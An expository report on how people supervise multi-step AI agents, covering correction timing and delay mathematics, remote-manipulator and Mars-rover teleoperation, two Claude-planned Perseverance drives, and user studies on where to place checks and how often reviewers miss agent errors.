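# How human correction steers AI agents: the feedback loop, its timing and the agent's autonomy

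## What a steering loop is and why its timing matters

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's expense software, and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. A person usually sets the task and can correct the agent as it works. A steering loop is the repeated cycle in which the person observes the agent, judges its work and corrects it, and the agent acts on the correction. Such loops are older than language models, the text-trained AI models behind most of today's software agents. Operators of undersea manipulators and planetary rovers also steered machines that did part of the work unattended, and they too had to work out how often to check on the machine and how quickly a correction had to arrive.

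Definitions of "agent" vary. Willison (2025) quotes a short one from Hannah Moran of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models: "Agents are models using tools in a loop." Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. This inner loop can run with nobody watching. The steering loop, in which people correct the agent, surrounds the inner loop and usually runs far more slowly.

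### The four stages

Anthropic illustrates an agent's work with the task of filing expenses from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photographed receipt, picks out the vendor and amount, assigns a category and submits the expense through the company's system. Suppose each receipt takes a minute, and on the third one the agent files a client dinner as a personal meal.

After six receipts, the traveler looks at the list (observe) and sees that a dinner is in the wrong category (judge). The traveler can tell because they know who was at the dinner, which the agent never knew. They type that dinners with clients count as entertainment (correct). The agent finishes the receipt it is working on, reads the message, moves the dinner to entertainment and files the next client dinner there too (take up).

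The check interval is the number of steps an agent takes, or the time it runs, between two points at which a person judges its work. Here it is six receipts. The correction delay is the time from the agent's mistake to the moment a correction changes what the agent does. If three minutes pass before the traveler looks, the traveler needs a minute to read and type, and the agent takes another minute to reach the message, the delay is five minutes. So even someone who watches every step can face a long delay if the agent reads new messages only when it has finished.

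Take-up is whether the agent follows a correction, and for how long. An agent that moves this dinner but files tomorrow's client dinner as a personal meal has followed the correction only once. A loop is tight when both the check interval and the correction delay are short.

### Four ways to build the loop

The loops in use today mostly combine four structures, which differ in who starts the correction and in whether the agent stands still meanwhile.

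| Structure | Who starts it | Does the agent wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | A rule fixed in advance stops the agent; the person, or an automated checker in the person's place, then agrees or objects | Yes, before acting |
| Interruption | The person, while the agent is running | No, it works on until the person steps in |
| Agent-initiated question | The agent, when it lacks information or a decision | Usually, at least on the part in doubt |
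| End review | The person, once the agent has finished | It has already stopped |

A gate can cover a single action or a whole plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default. In its Plan Mode, the user instead reads, edits and approves the whole plan before anything happens. According to Anthropic, users tend to want to exercise judgment on the plan. Approving each action lets the user catch a mistake before it has any effect, as long as they read the request. With a gate on the plan, the user can catch a bad strategy but not mistakes in carrying it out, which is why Plan Mode users can still interrupt.

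A person has to be watching an agent to interrupt it, and the agent has to recognize that it doesn't know something before it can ask. In the receipts example, the system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent asks whether it may fetch the expense policy before trying again. Interruptions and questions seem to catch different problems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code most often stops itself to offer the user a choice between approaches, while people most often interrupt to supply missing technical context or a correction. An agent can hardly ask about a fact it hasn't noticed is missing, so its questions are a poor replacement for a person who is watching.

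End review is the familiar arrangement in programming. Osmani's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)* gives an example in which the agent writes the code and the developer reads the changed lines before merging them into the shared program. Nobody has to watch the work in progress, but a mistake made in the first minute can go uncorrected until the task ends.

Developers choose how much of each structure an agent gets. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. This differs from capability, since a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper describes five levels of autonomy by the user's role.

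- An operator makes the long-term plans, and the agent helps on request or offers suggestions that it carries out only on approval.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can at any time do some of the agent's steps in its place (a takeover).
- A consultant answers the agent's questions about preferences and can pause it or request changes, but may have no way to take over.
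- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues walk one imagined agent through all five levels with the same model, the same tools and the same request for a report on the economics of generative AI, changing only its points of contact with the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale to sort agents by risk and traces such scales back to the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea teleoperation. The five levels are descriptive and don't settle which one suits a given task, but they show that a developer can tighten or loosen a steering loop without changing the model. At the top level hardly any loop remains, because the user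 can only end a run with an off-switch, not redirect it.

### How a late correction does harm

A late correction is often worse than a weak one, because it responds to a situation that no longer exists. The mathematics magazine Plus uses the example of a shower. The water is cold, so the bather turns up the heat. Nothing happens while the hot water travels through the pipes, so the bather turns it up further. Then the water arrives far too hot, the bather turns it down too far, and the cycle starts again.

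A few lines of arithmetic reproduce this. Let x be the size of an error, and suppose that at every step somebody subtracts a fraction g of the error as it stood one step earlier:

x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t−1)

With the last two values of the error both at 10, the next six are as follows (rounded to one decimal).

| Strength g | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
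| 0.25 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 |

At g = 1 the first correction removes the whole error. But the second correction still uses the old reading of 10, so it subtracts another 10 and creates an equally large error in the opposite direction. The error then swings back and forth forever, and if g is above 1 the swings grow. If each correction is only a quarter of the old error, the error shrinks smoothly. The delay causes all of the trouble at g = 1, since a full-strength correction based on a fresh reading would have removed the error in one step. Older readings shrink the safe range further. The error dies away only if g is below 1 when the reading is one step old, below about 0.62 at two steps, and below about 0.15 at ten.

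The same limit holds when someone corrects continuously, as a driver does with a steering wheel. In one model of this, the error x(t) changes at the rate −K·x(t−d), where K is the strength of the correction (the share of the error it removes per unit of time) and d is the delay. The error dies away only if K·d is positive and below π/2, or about 1.57. Bertram derives this in *Delay-Differential Equations*, lecture notes from Florida State University, by measuring time in units of the delay and trying a solution of the form e^(λt), which gives the condition λ = −K·d·e^(−λ). A solution shrinks if the real part of λ is negative and grows if it is positive. When the real part is zero, the error swings at constant height. As K·d rises from zero, this first happens at π/2. Each full swing then takes four delays, so the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late.

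If water takes ten seconds to travel through the shower pipe, then under the rule the bather can correct at most about 16 percent of the error per second. Doubling the delay halves that limit. Someone who can't shorten the delay has to correct more gently, so the error lasts longer.

The brain stem also corrects with a delay when it adjusts breathing to the level of carbon dioxide in the blood. In Cheyne-Stokes breathing, a few deep breaths alternate with a few shallow ones in cycles of about 1.2 minutes, and the leading explanation is that this delayed loop is unstable. Bertram analyzes a model of the loop that uses a somewhat longer equation and a delay of 18 to 30 seconds. In clinical data from 2000, the patients who breathed this way fell on the unstable side of the boundary the model predicts.

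The rule describes continuous correction of a single quantity. A person directing a language-model agent sends separate messages, each with its own content, so nobody can use π/2 to work out how often to check a coding agent. But corrections to software agents can also rest on stale readings. Suppose the traveler notices that the agent has mixed up two expense categories and writes "swap those two". If the agent has meanwhile read the company's policy and swapped them itself, obeying the message will restore the mistake, as in the g = 1 row of the table. An instruction that names the desired result ("client dinners go under entertainment") is less likely to go wrong after a delay than one that names a change.

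Delay also does damage without any swinging, because the agent keeps building on the mistake. Feng and colleagues note that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes, and nobody can take back some steps, such as an email to a customer. But each check takes the person's time and may hold up the work, so constant checking isn't the right answer.

### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, written before AI agents existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people cannot always intervene effectively in the machines they build. He granted that they can perhaps understand any machine eventually. But a machine that works much faster than they do may finish its task long before they understand what it is doing, and then their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

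Wiener's article also describes human action as "a feedback action", so the power to stop a machine is of little use without timely information about when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient can't stand up because they no longer sense their body's position. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A better off-switch would not have helped, because the owner could already have halted the factory on any day of those six months. In the terms used here, the loop failed at observing and judging.

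Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The first instruction therefore matters more when the loop gives people little chance to correct the machine later.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers-playing program, disagreed in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History), and any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from rules the programmer gave it. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". His point about intentions is somewhat persuasive against talk of machines with a will of their own, but it doesn't answer the argument about speed, because the bottle factory has no will either and does exactly what its owner asked.

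People and AI agents now routinely work at different paces. *The Coming Loop*, a developer's essay from June 2026, describes Claude Code working on a problem uninterrupted for thirty minutes or more, whereas a person used to be much more involved.

### Correcting the run, or correcting the agent

When the traveler tells the agent to refile a dinner, the correction applies only to the current run, and the agent may make the same mistake on next month's trip. The traveler could instead write the correction into the agent's standing instructions as a rule. These instructions are part of what developers call the harness, which means the instructions and guardrails around the model or, more broadly, everything in the agent except the model.

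Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, distinguishes two ways people respond to a result they don't like. Someone "in the loop" fixes the result or tells the agent to fix it, while someone "on the loop" changes the harness that produced it. Morris favors working on the loop because agents write code faster than people can inspect it, so a person who insists on reading every line becomes the bottleneck. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) reserves the phrase "steering loop" for this slower activity, in which a person improves the agent's guides and checks whenever a problem keeps coming back. This report uses the phrase for both kinds of correction. Robot developers can also train the model itself on people's corrections.

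Changing the harness can also shorten the correction delay within a run by having software do some of the judging. Automated tests and style checkers respond in milliseconds to seconds, and the agent can fix what they flag before a person sees it. They reliably catch duplicated code and missing tests. According to the same article, they do not reliably catch misdiagnosed problems, unnecessary features or misunderstood instructions, so a person still has to check for those.

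A person can correct a single result, such as a misfiled dinner, after one look at the list, but needs to know that a mistake recurs before changing a standing rule. Wiener made the same distinction in his discussion of game-playing machines, between playing the current game by a settled policy and studying the record of many games to find a better policy. A rule change also takes longer to judge, because a traveler who adds a rule about client dinners won't know whether it works until the agent has filed the receipts from another trip.

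## Remote manipulators and Mars rovers: correction across a time delay

A remote manipulator is a mechanical arm that copies an operator's movements at a distance. Engineers began to develop such arms in the 1940s so that people in nuclear laboratories could handle radioactive material from behind a barrier. These operators saw every movement as it happened. But a radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth controlling an arm there would see the effect of a movement at least 2.6 seconds after making it. Some engineers suspected that nobody could do careful work with such a delay.

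### Move and wait

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, tested remote manipulation under a time delay at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Operators had to grasp a small block with a remote hand that could move in two directions and close its jaws. They could see the hand clearly, but worked with simulated delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, tested complex tasks as well as simple ones.

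Most of Ferrell's operators came up with the same strategy, called move-and-wait, without instruction. They moved the hand without seeing the result, stopped, and waited one full delay to see where it had ended up. Then they judged the remaining error and moved again. Because the hand stays still during the wait, the operator always corrects a current error and avoids the swings that come from correcting an outdated one.

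The strategy costs time, and the cost is easy to predict. If a task takes T₀ seconds without delay and the operator has to stop and wait N times, each time for a delay of d seconds, the task takes about

T = T₀ + N·d

The number of waits, N, depends on how precise the task is. Ferrell found that N rises linearly with the logarithm of the distance the hand must travel divided by the final error the task allows, so each halving of the permitted error adds the same number of waits. N hardly depends on the delay, so an engineer can watch someone do a task without delay and predict how long it will take with one. Suppose a task takes six seconds without delay and needs ten waits.

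| Time from a movement to seeing its effect | Predicted completion time |
|---|---|
| None | 6 seconds |
| 1 second | 16 seconds |
| 2.6 seconds (Moon) | 32 seconds |
| 3.2 seconds (the longest delay in the 1963 experiment) | 38 seconds |
| About 6 minutes (Mars at its closest) | About an hour |
| 40 minutes (Mars near its farthest) | 6 hours 40 minutes |

Ferrell's device was very simple, which left open whether the rule would hold for a real arm. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test on a manipulator with six degrees of freedom, which followed the operator's arm and hand almost naturally. He produced the delay by threading one videotape through two recorders. The first recorded the camera's picture, and the second played it back from a point 26.25 inches further along the tape. The tape moved at 7.5 inches per second, so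 the picture arrived 3.5 seconds late. Three operators performed easy and hard versions of three tasks: stacking blocks, moving a peg from one hole to another, and fitting a plate over a peg.

The tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay as without it. Average completion time again rose nearly linearly with the average number of waits, and each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds. This relationship held across all the tasks and both levels of difficulty, though the sample was small, with only three operators.

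Black also timed the parts of each task separately. The delay slowed carrying an object across the table the least, since the operators could do it in a few large movements. It slowed the final positioning the most, because the operators could no longer wiggle the object back and forth until it looked right, as they had done without a delay. For the plate, a tighter hole made little difference to positioning time without the delay but a clear difference with it.

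The arm also gave operators no sense of touch in these tests, so they sometimes pressed it against the table without noticing, which jammed it in every direction but up. Because of the delay, several rounds of moving and waiting could pass before they found out. Holding still during a wait was hard too, because breathing alone could shift the control arm, so Black recommended a lock to hold it in place.

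In a later simulation at NASA's Langley Research Center, operators switched from continuous control to move-and-wait once the delay reached a quarter of a second. They took longer as the delay grew, but their accuracy in aligning parts did not fall. So people can steer accurately across a delay if they work slowly and if the machine and its surroundings, such as a block on a table, stay still while they wait. An agent that keeps working until the next message arrives does not meet the second condition.

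### Sending goals instead of movements

Nobody can shorten the signal's trip to the Moon, so the way to reduce the total delay is to reduce the number of waits. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in IEEE Spectrum's *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed giving the remote machine its own computer. The operator would send a goal, such as getting an object, instead of each hand movement. The remote computer would read the machine's sensors and make the small corrections without the delay, so a task that had needed ten waits might need only two.

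They called this supervisory control, and their design has three loops.

- In the remote loop, the machine senses, acts and corrects itself in pursuit of a short-range goal.
- In the supervisory loop, the person sets the next goal from time to time, adjusts the machine's settings and, if necessary, guides the hand directly.
- In the local loop, the person tries out commands on a computer model of the remote machine, which gives an immediate if imperfect preview of what will happen.

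One example of the remote loop is a system from the same MIT laboratory at the end of the 1970s. The operator pressed buttons to record a short program for taking a nut off a bolt. The hand grasped the nut, turned it half a turn and pulled. If the sensors measured more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the hand went back, let go and started again. Otherwise, the nut was free and the program ended. Because the operator had defined "still on" in advance, they no longer had to check the nut after every half turn.

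A person can still help the machine without guiding any of its movements, by pointing out an intermediate step. In an example by Ferrell and Sheridan, a hand has to move block A to a new place, but block B is in the way. With ten possible positions along each axis, a computer searching for the best sequence of movements has to consider two million combinations of hand and block positions. If a person tells it to move B aside first and then move A, it has to do two searches of 20,000 combinations each.

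Ferrell and Sheridan thought direct control was quicker than supervisory control when the delay was short, but that as the delay grew, the quickest arrangement would leave more to the machine. They stopped short of leaving everything to it, because a machine with no supervisor would have to be versatile enough to handle whatever came up, and they could not say how long it would take. They also expected that fixing a failure in a complex machine might take a lot of communication, so a system that normally needs few messages may suddenly need many.

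The early evidence for supervisory control was mixed. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967), operators moved a simulated block into a hole on a computer screen. They could steer the hand themselves or call up automatic routines for the three delicate steps: grasping the block, finding the hole and lowering the block into it. The routines reduced the operators' workload more than they sped up the task, and learning to use them took more training than direct control did. Ferrell and Sheridan, describing the same work, add that operators at first did worse on the part they still had to do by hand, apparently because they took the help as a chance to relax.

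Operators' trust in the routines also mattered. The display went dark while a routine ran, but operators could ask for it back. They tended to want some view of the work for reassurance, and they asked for it often when the routines had bugs. Checking on an unreliable routine takes up some of the time it saves. When operators steered by hand, intermittent pictures didn't seem to hurt performance, since someone who has to wait for the result of a movement anyway gains little from watching all of it. McCandlish suggested that several operators might share one video channel.

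Supervisory control leaves open how much the person hands over. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, answered with the ten-level scale that later scales of agent autonomy descend from. At level 1 the person does all the deciding. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, then recommends one, then selects one, but the person remains free to do something else. The loop loosens from there:

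- At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves.
- At level 6 it announces its choice early enough for the person to stop it.
- At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did.
- At level 8 it reports only if the person asks.
- At level 9 it reports only if it judges that the person should know.
- At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

Level 5 is an approval gate, and level 7 allows only an end review. The scale is based on who decides and doesn't account for delay, which can make some levels impractical. At level 6, for example, a machine on Mars would have to announce each choice and wait long enough for a veto to arrive, so it would be about as slow as one that waits for approval.

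### Planning by the Martian day

Ferrell and Sheridan judged the Moon's delay of 2.6 seconds perhaps tolerable and Mars's "certainly" excessive. They gave 188 seconds as the minimum for Mars, but that is about the one-way signal time when the planets are closest, so the full loop takes at least six minutes and usually much longer. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA center that operates the rovers, gives the average distance as 225 million kilometers in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. Light crosses that distance in 12.5 minutes. In December 2025, with Mars almost on the far side of the Sun, a signal took about twenty minutes each way.

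The delay is longer than even the forty-minute round trip, because a rover and its team are not in constant contact. Orbiters relay most of the rover's data as they pass overhead, and antennas on Earth also serve other spacecraft. The team therefore plans by the sol, the Martian day of 24 hours and 40 minutes. Usually, the rover receives its commands in the Martian morning, carries them out during the day and sends back pictures and measurements in the afternoon. During the Martian night, the team works out where the rover is and whether anything went wrong, then writes, checks and sends the next plan. A plan covers where to drive, what to photograph or measure, when to contact an orbiter and under what conditions to stop.

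If the rover takes a wrong turn at noon, the team can find out that afternoon, but the correction doesn't take effect until the next morning. The correction delay is then most of a day. Signal travel accounts for only about forty minutes of it, so a faster signal would barely help. When working hours on Earth and daylight at the rover fall out of step, the data can arrive too late for the next morning's plan, and the team has to plan two or more sols at once.

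Under this schedule, the ten-wait task from the table would take ten sols. Move-and-wait still works on Mars because the rover can stop safely and stand still overnight, but it is very slow. The distance a rover can cover in a sol therefore depends heavily on how much of the driving it can do without further instructions from Earth.

### What Perseverance decides alone

The Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021, has a self-driving system called AutoNav. According to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*, planners on Earth map out the general route and the rover handles the details of crossing the terrain. It photographs the ground ahead, works out which rocks and slopes to avoid and picks a path toward its next target. This is the same remote loop as in 1967, except that it uses cameras instead of touch sensors.

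Curiosity, which landed in 2012, has an earlier version of AutoNav and covers only about 20 meters an hour with it. Perseverance can plan its path while its wheels are turning, and JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel* gives its possible top speed as 120 meters an hour. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) reports that Perseverance had done about 90 percent of its traveling autonomously by its 1,312th sol, in October 2024, compared with about 6.2 percent for Curiosity.

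The mission's own breakdown of distance by driving mode gives a lower autonomous share. The rover drove about 22.3 kilometers, or 75 percent of the total, in the mode that detects and avoids hazards. It drove another 24 percent "unguarded", following the planners' path without checking for hazards. The lower share and the higher one evidently count different things as autonomous. By either measure, the rover chose its own way for most of the distance, unlike Curiosity.

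| | Steering around hazards itself | Unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 22,332 m | 7,275 m |
| Average speed | 92 m per hour | 83 m per hour |
| Longest distance in one sol | 331 m | 78 m |

The rover was only about a tenth faster when it steered itself, but its longest distance in a sol was more than four times as great. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how far the rover can go on one set of commands. Planners can confirm that the ground is safe only as far as their latest pictures show it clearly, while a self-driving rover takes new pictures as it goes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because planners also have reasons to choose unguarded driving for short moves, and those moves don't show how far the rover could have gone. But the result fits the formula for move-and-wait, in which a machine saves time by needing fewer waits, even if it moves no faster.

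Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometer wide, was a harder test for AutoNav. JPL says Perseverance crossed it in about a third of the time other NASA rovers would have needed. The comparison is an estimate, because no other rover has driven there.

With AutoNav, people still choose the destination and the general route, and they review the drive afterwards. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that JPL's Caspian visualization tool helps with this review by showing why the rover chose one path over the alternatives. Planners could see a strange detour on a map of the rover's path, but to write a better plan they also need to know what the rover took for an obstacle.

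### Two drives planned by Claude

The drive in that visualization was one of two, on December 8 and 10, 2025, for which Anthropic's Claude did the planning that people on Earth normally do. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* calls the commands for these drives the first that an AI had written for the rover. The model used high-resolution images from a camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter to plot a route with waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. JPL says the model used the same imagery and data as human planners.

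Particle.news' *Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Mars Drives Using Claude*, a summary of the announcements, describes the steps between the model and the rover. Claude identified hazards from the pictures and elevation data, laid a continuous path between them and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format for rover instructions. JPL's engineers reviewed the commands and changed them slightly before sending them. They also checked the plan on a digital twin, a software replica of the rover. Ferrell and Sheridan had sketched this kind of local loop, in which people try a command on a nearby model before sending it to a distant machine.

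The engineers put an approval gate on the whole plan. The gate's position matters more on Mars than it would on Earth, because once the rover sets off, it will probably finish the drive before a correction can reach it. Before the plan is sent, an engineer can fix a badly placed waypoint in a few minutes. During the drive, only the rover's own hazard avoidance can make up for a mistake in the plan, and only if its cameras detect a hazard. The rover would steer around a rock that Claude had missed, but it would still drive to a waypoint of no scientific interest.

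Perseverance drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10. The second drive, along the rim of Jezero Crater, took two and a half hours, according to *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). That works out to 98 meters an hour, slightly above the rover's average when it steers itself. JPL's map shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines, and the visualization shows the alternative paths the rover evaluated. Claude's plan replaced the human draft, but AutoNav still navigated between the waypoints as usual.

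Perseverance had already covered longer distances with human planners, so the drives are evidence that the model can produce a usable route under review, but not that it plans better than people do. There were also only two drives, and because engineers changed the plans, we can't tell how the unedited versions would have fared. Particle.news reports a saving of roughly half the planning time, which is more promising. Faster planning doesn't by itself shorten the correction delay, because a finished plan still has to wait for the next chance to send it. It could help on days when the rover's data arrives late and the team would otherwise run out of time to plan a drive.

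## When to check a multi-step agent: a model and an experiment

A rover team can correct a drive only about once per sol, but someone whose agent is filling a shopping cart can check at any moment and has to choose when. Checking every step can take as long as doing the job by hand, but a mistake found only at the final review may mean redoing most of the task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as a calculation of the user's time and tests the result on 48 people.

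### How people look for a mistake

The researchers first watched eight people supervise real agents on five tasks: planning a trip, ordering pizza ingredients, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. The agents worked mostly by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four.

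Most of them dealt with mistakes in the same order:

1. Confirm: they compared the final screenshot with what they had wanted.
2. Diagnose: if something was off, they went back to the beginning of the record and looked through the steps until they found the first wrong one.
3. Correct: they told the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated everything from that step onward.

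All 40 trials reached the first stage, 35 the second and 33 the third. The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's activity list and what it had done. In one case the list entry was "click July 4th" but the screenshot showed July 9th selected, so a person who read only the list would have booked the wrong dates.

Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six also said that being able to take control at any time left them unsure when to look. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose approval gates at well-chosen points, where the person confirms the finished steps instead of approving the next one.

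### Calculating where to put the checks

Suppose a task has N steps, and the agent gets each step m right with probability p(m) if all earlier steps are right. After the first mistake, all later steps count as wrong. The formula adds up the time spent confirming the state at each check, diagnosing each inspected step, correcting mistakes, and redoing each repeated step. It leaves out the agent's first run, which takes the same time under every schedule of checks.

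Let V(i) be the expected time still to come when the person has confirmed everything up to step i and all later checks are in the best places. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(steps i+1 to j all right) · V(j) + Σ P(first mistake at m) · [diagnose steps i+1 to m + correct m + redo steps m to j + V(m−1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j. V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible j. The last term is V(m−1) because the person now knows that the work is right up to step m−1, but the agent can fail again on the steps it redoes.

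The algorithm uses dynamic programming. It starts at the end of the task, where V(N) is zero because nothing remains to be done, and works backward, using the values it has already computed to find the best next check from each earlier step. Correction time doesn't affect which schedule is best, because the person eventually has to correct every mistake under any schedule.

In the paper's five-step example, the agent gets the steps right with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing each add one unit to the total. The best schedule has the first check after step 2. If both steps are right, the next check comes after step 5. If only step 2 is wrong, the agent redoes it and does step 3 before the next check. Calculated from the formula, the total is 7.5 units for this schedule, 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for a single check at the end.

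A two-step task is small enough to do by hand. The paper doesn't include one, so the following figures are a new calculation from its formula, again with each cost at one unit and correction time left out. Let p be the chance of getting each step right. When one step remains,

V(1) = 1 + (1 − p) · (1 + 1 + V(1)), so V(1) = (3 − 2p) / p

which comes to 1.33 units at 90 percent success and 4 units at 50 percent. Checking both steps costs twice that. With a single check at the end, a mistake in step 1 costs one unit to diagnose and two to redo, and a mistake in step 2 costs two to diagnose and one to redo:

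V(0) = 1 + (1 − p) · (1 + 2 + V(0)) + p · (1 − p) · (2 + 1 + V(1))

| Success per step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| 62% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The two schedules break even where p² + p = 1, when p is about 62 percent. Above that, the middle check usually finds nothing wrong and takes more time than it saves. Below it, the agent builds the second step on a bad first one so often that checking in the middle is quicker.

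These results depend heavily on counting the time the agent spends redoing its work as the user's time. If the user does something else in the meantime, redoing takes none of their time, and the middle check in the two-step task always adds p units to the user's time, however unreliable the agent is. A user who sits and waits for an agent should therefore check more often than one who has other work to do.

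### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues compared the calculated schedule with a single check at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community, and each person used both schedules in three kinds of task, in varying order. The researchers simulated the agents, so they could fix each agent's speed and decide where it went wrong. They took the mistakes from real failures, such as an agent that didn't replace an out-of-stock item or went to the tomatoes when it needed onions.

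| | Shopping cart | Image editing | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Assumed success per step | 87.5% | 91% | 93% |
| Agent's time per step | 20 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Average time, one check at the end | 273 s | 233 s | 314 s |
| Average time, intermediate checks | 225 s | 216 s | 265 s |
| Time saved | 17.4% | 7.5% | 15.6% |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.044 |

Overall, intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54 percent, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (t(143) = 5.52, p < 0.001). The test treats the 144 pairs of trials as independent, but each person contributed three, so it probably overstates the certainty somewhat. The evidence is strongest for shopping. If the schedule had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 42 for image editing and one in 23 for Overcooked.

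The effect of intermediate checks depended on where the mistake was. They cut the time by about 29 percent when the mistake came early and by about 2 percent when it came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5 percent, because the person had stopped several times to confirm work that was fine.

Each of the compared trials contained a mistake, which favors intermediate checks. At the assumed success rates, roughly a third of runs would have no mistakes, and in those runs the checks could only add time. The researchers also spread the mistakes over early, middle and late steps, which works slightly against intermediate checks because an agent with a constant success rate makes its first mistake early more often than late. In the 12-step image task, nearly half of first mistakes would fall in the first four steps and about a fifth in the last four.

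Participants spent most of the experiment waiting for the agent, whose work took up 78 percent of the average trial. Confirming took 13 percent and diagnosing 9 percent. Intermediate checks reduced redoing by 22 percent and diagnosing by 17 percent but increased the total time spent confirming. The study therefore shows that people who watch an agent finish sooner with intermediate checks, but it is much less clear whether the checks save any attention.

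Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 percent) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Participants had complained that with only a final check, they didn't know where to start looking, which may explain more of this preference than the half minute saved. In the survey, 77 percent disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. Some still wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered trivial, such as grocery shopping, even though agents often failed at them.

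No participant tried checking after every step or at random points. Zhou and colleagues covered those cases with a simulation, running each schedule 5,000 times. Too few random checks led to a lot of redoing, and too many took up time. The calculated schedule did slightly better than the best random one, which had the same number of checks. A user could therefore get most of the benefit without the algorithm, by having about the right number of checks.

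### When people miss the mistake

The formula assumes that results are clearly right or wrong and that a person who looks at a wrong one will notice. Neither assumption always held in the eight-person study. One agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, which was not clearly wrong. In five trials, participants missed a mistake.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines this more closely in three studies with twelve people each. In the first, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

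In the second study, participants judged finished work using three different summaries. They recognized wrong answers 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions and 65 percent of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The third study tested an improved display based on that list. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before.

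A missed mistake does more harm in this scheme than the formula allows for. Once a person has confirmed a step, the algorithm treats everything before it as correct, so a later diagnosis starts from the wrong place. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give a formula for the error that remains after imperfect checks. Suppose an agent gets a step wrong 10 percent of the time, and its user recognizes 65 percent of wrong results and accepts all the right ones. After one check, 3.7 percent of accepted steps are still wrong. A second, independent check would reduce this to 1.3 percent, but a second look by the same person is not independent, since a process that seemed reasonable the first time will probably seem reasonable again. People may also check less carefully the more often an agent asks for confirmation.

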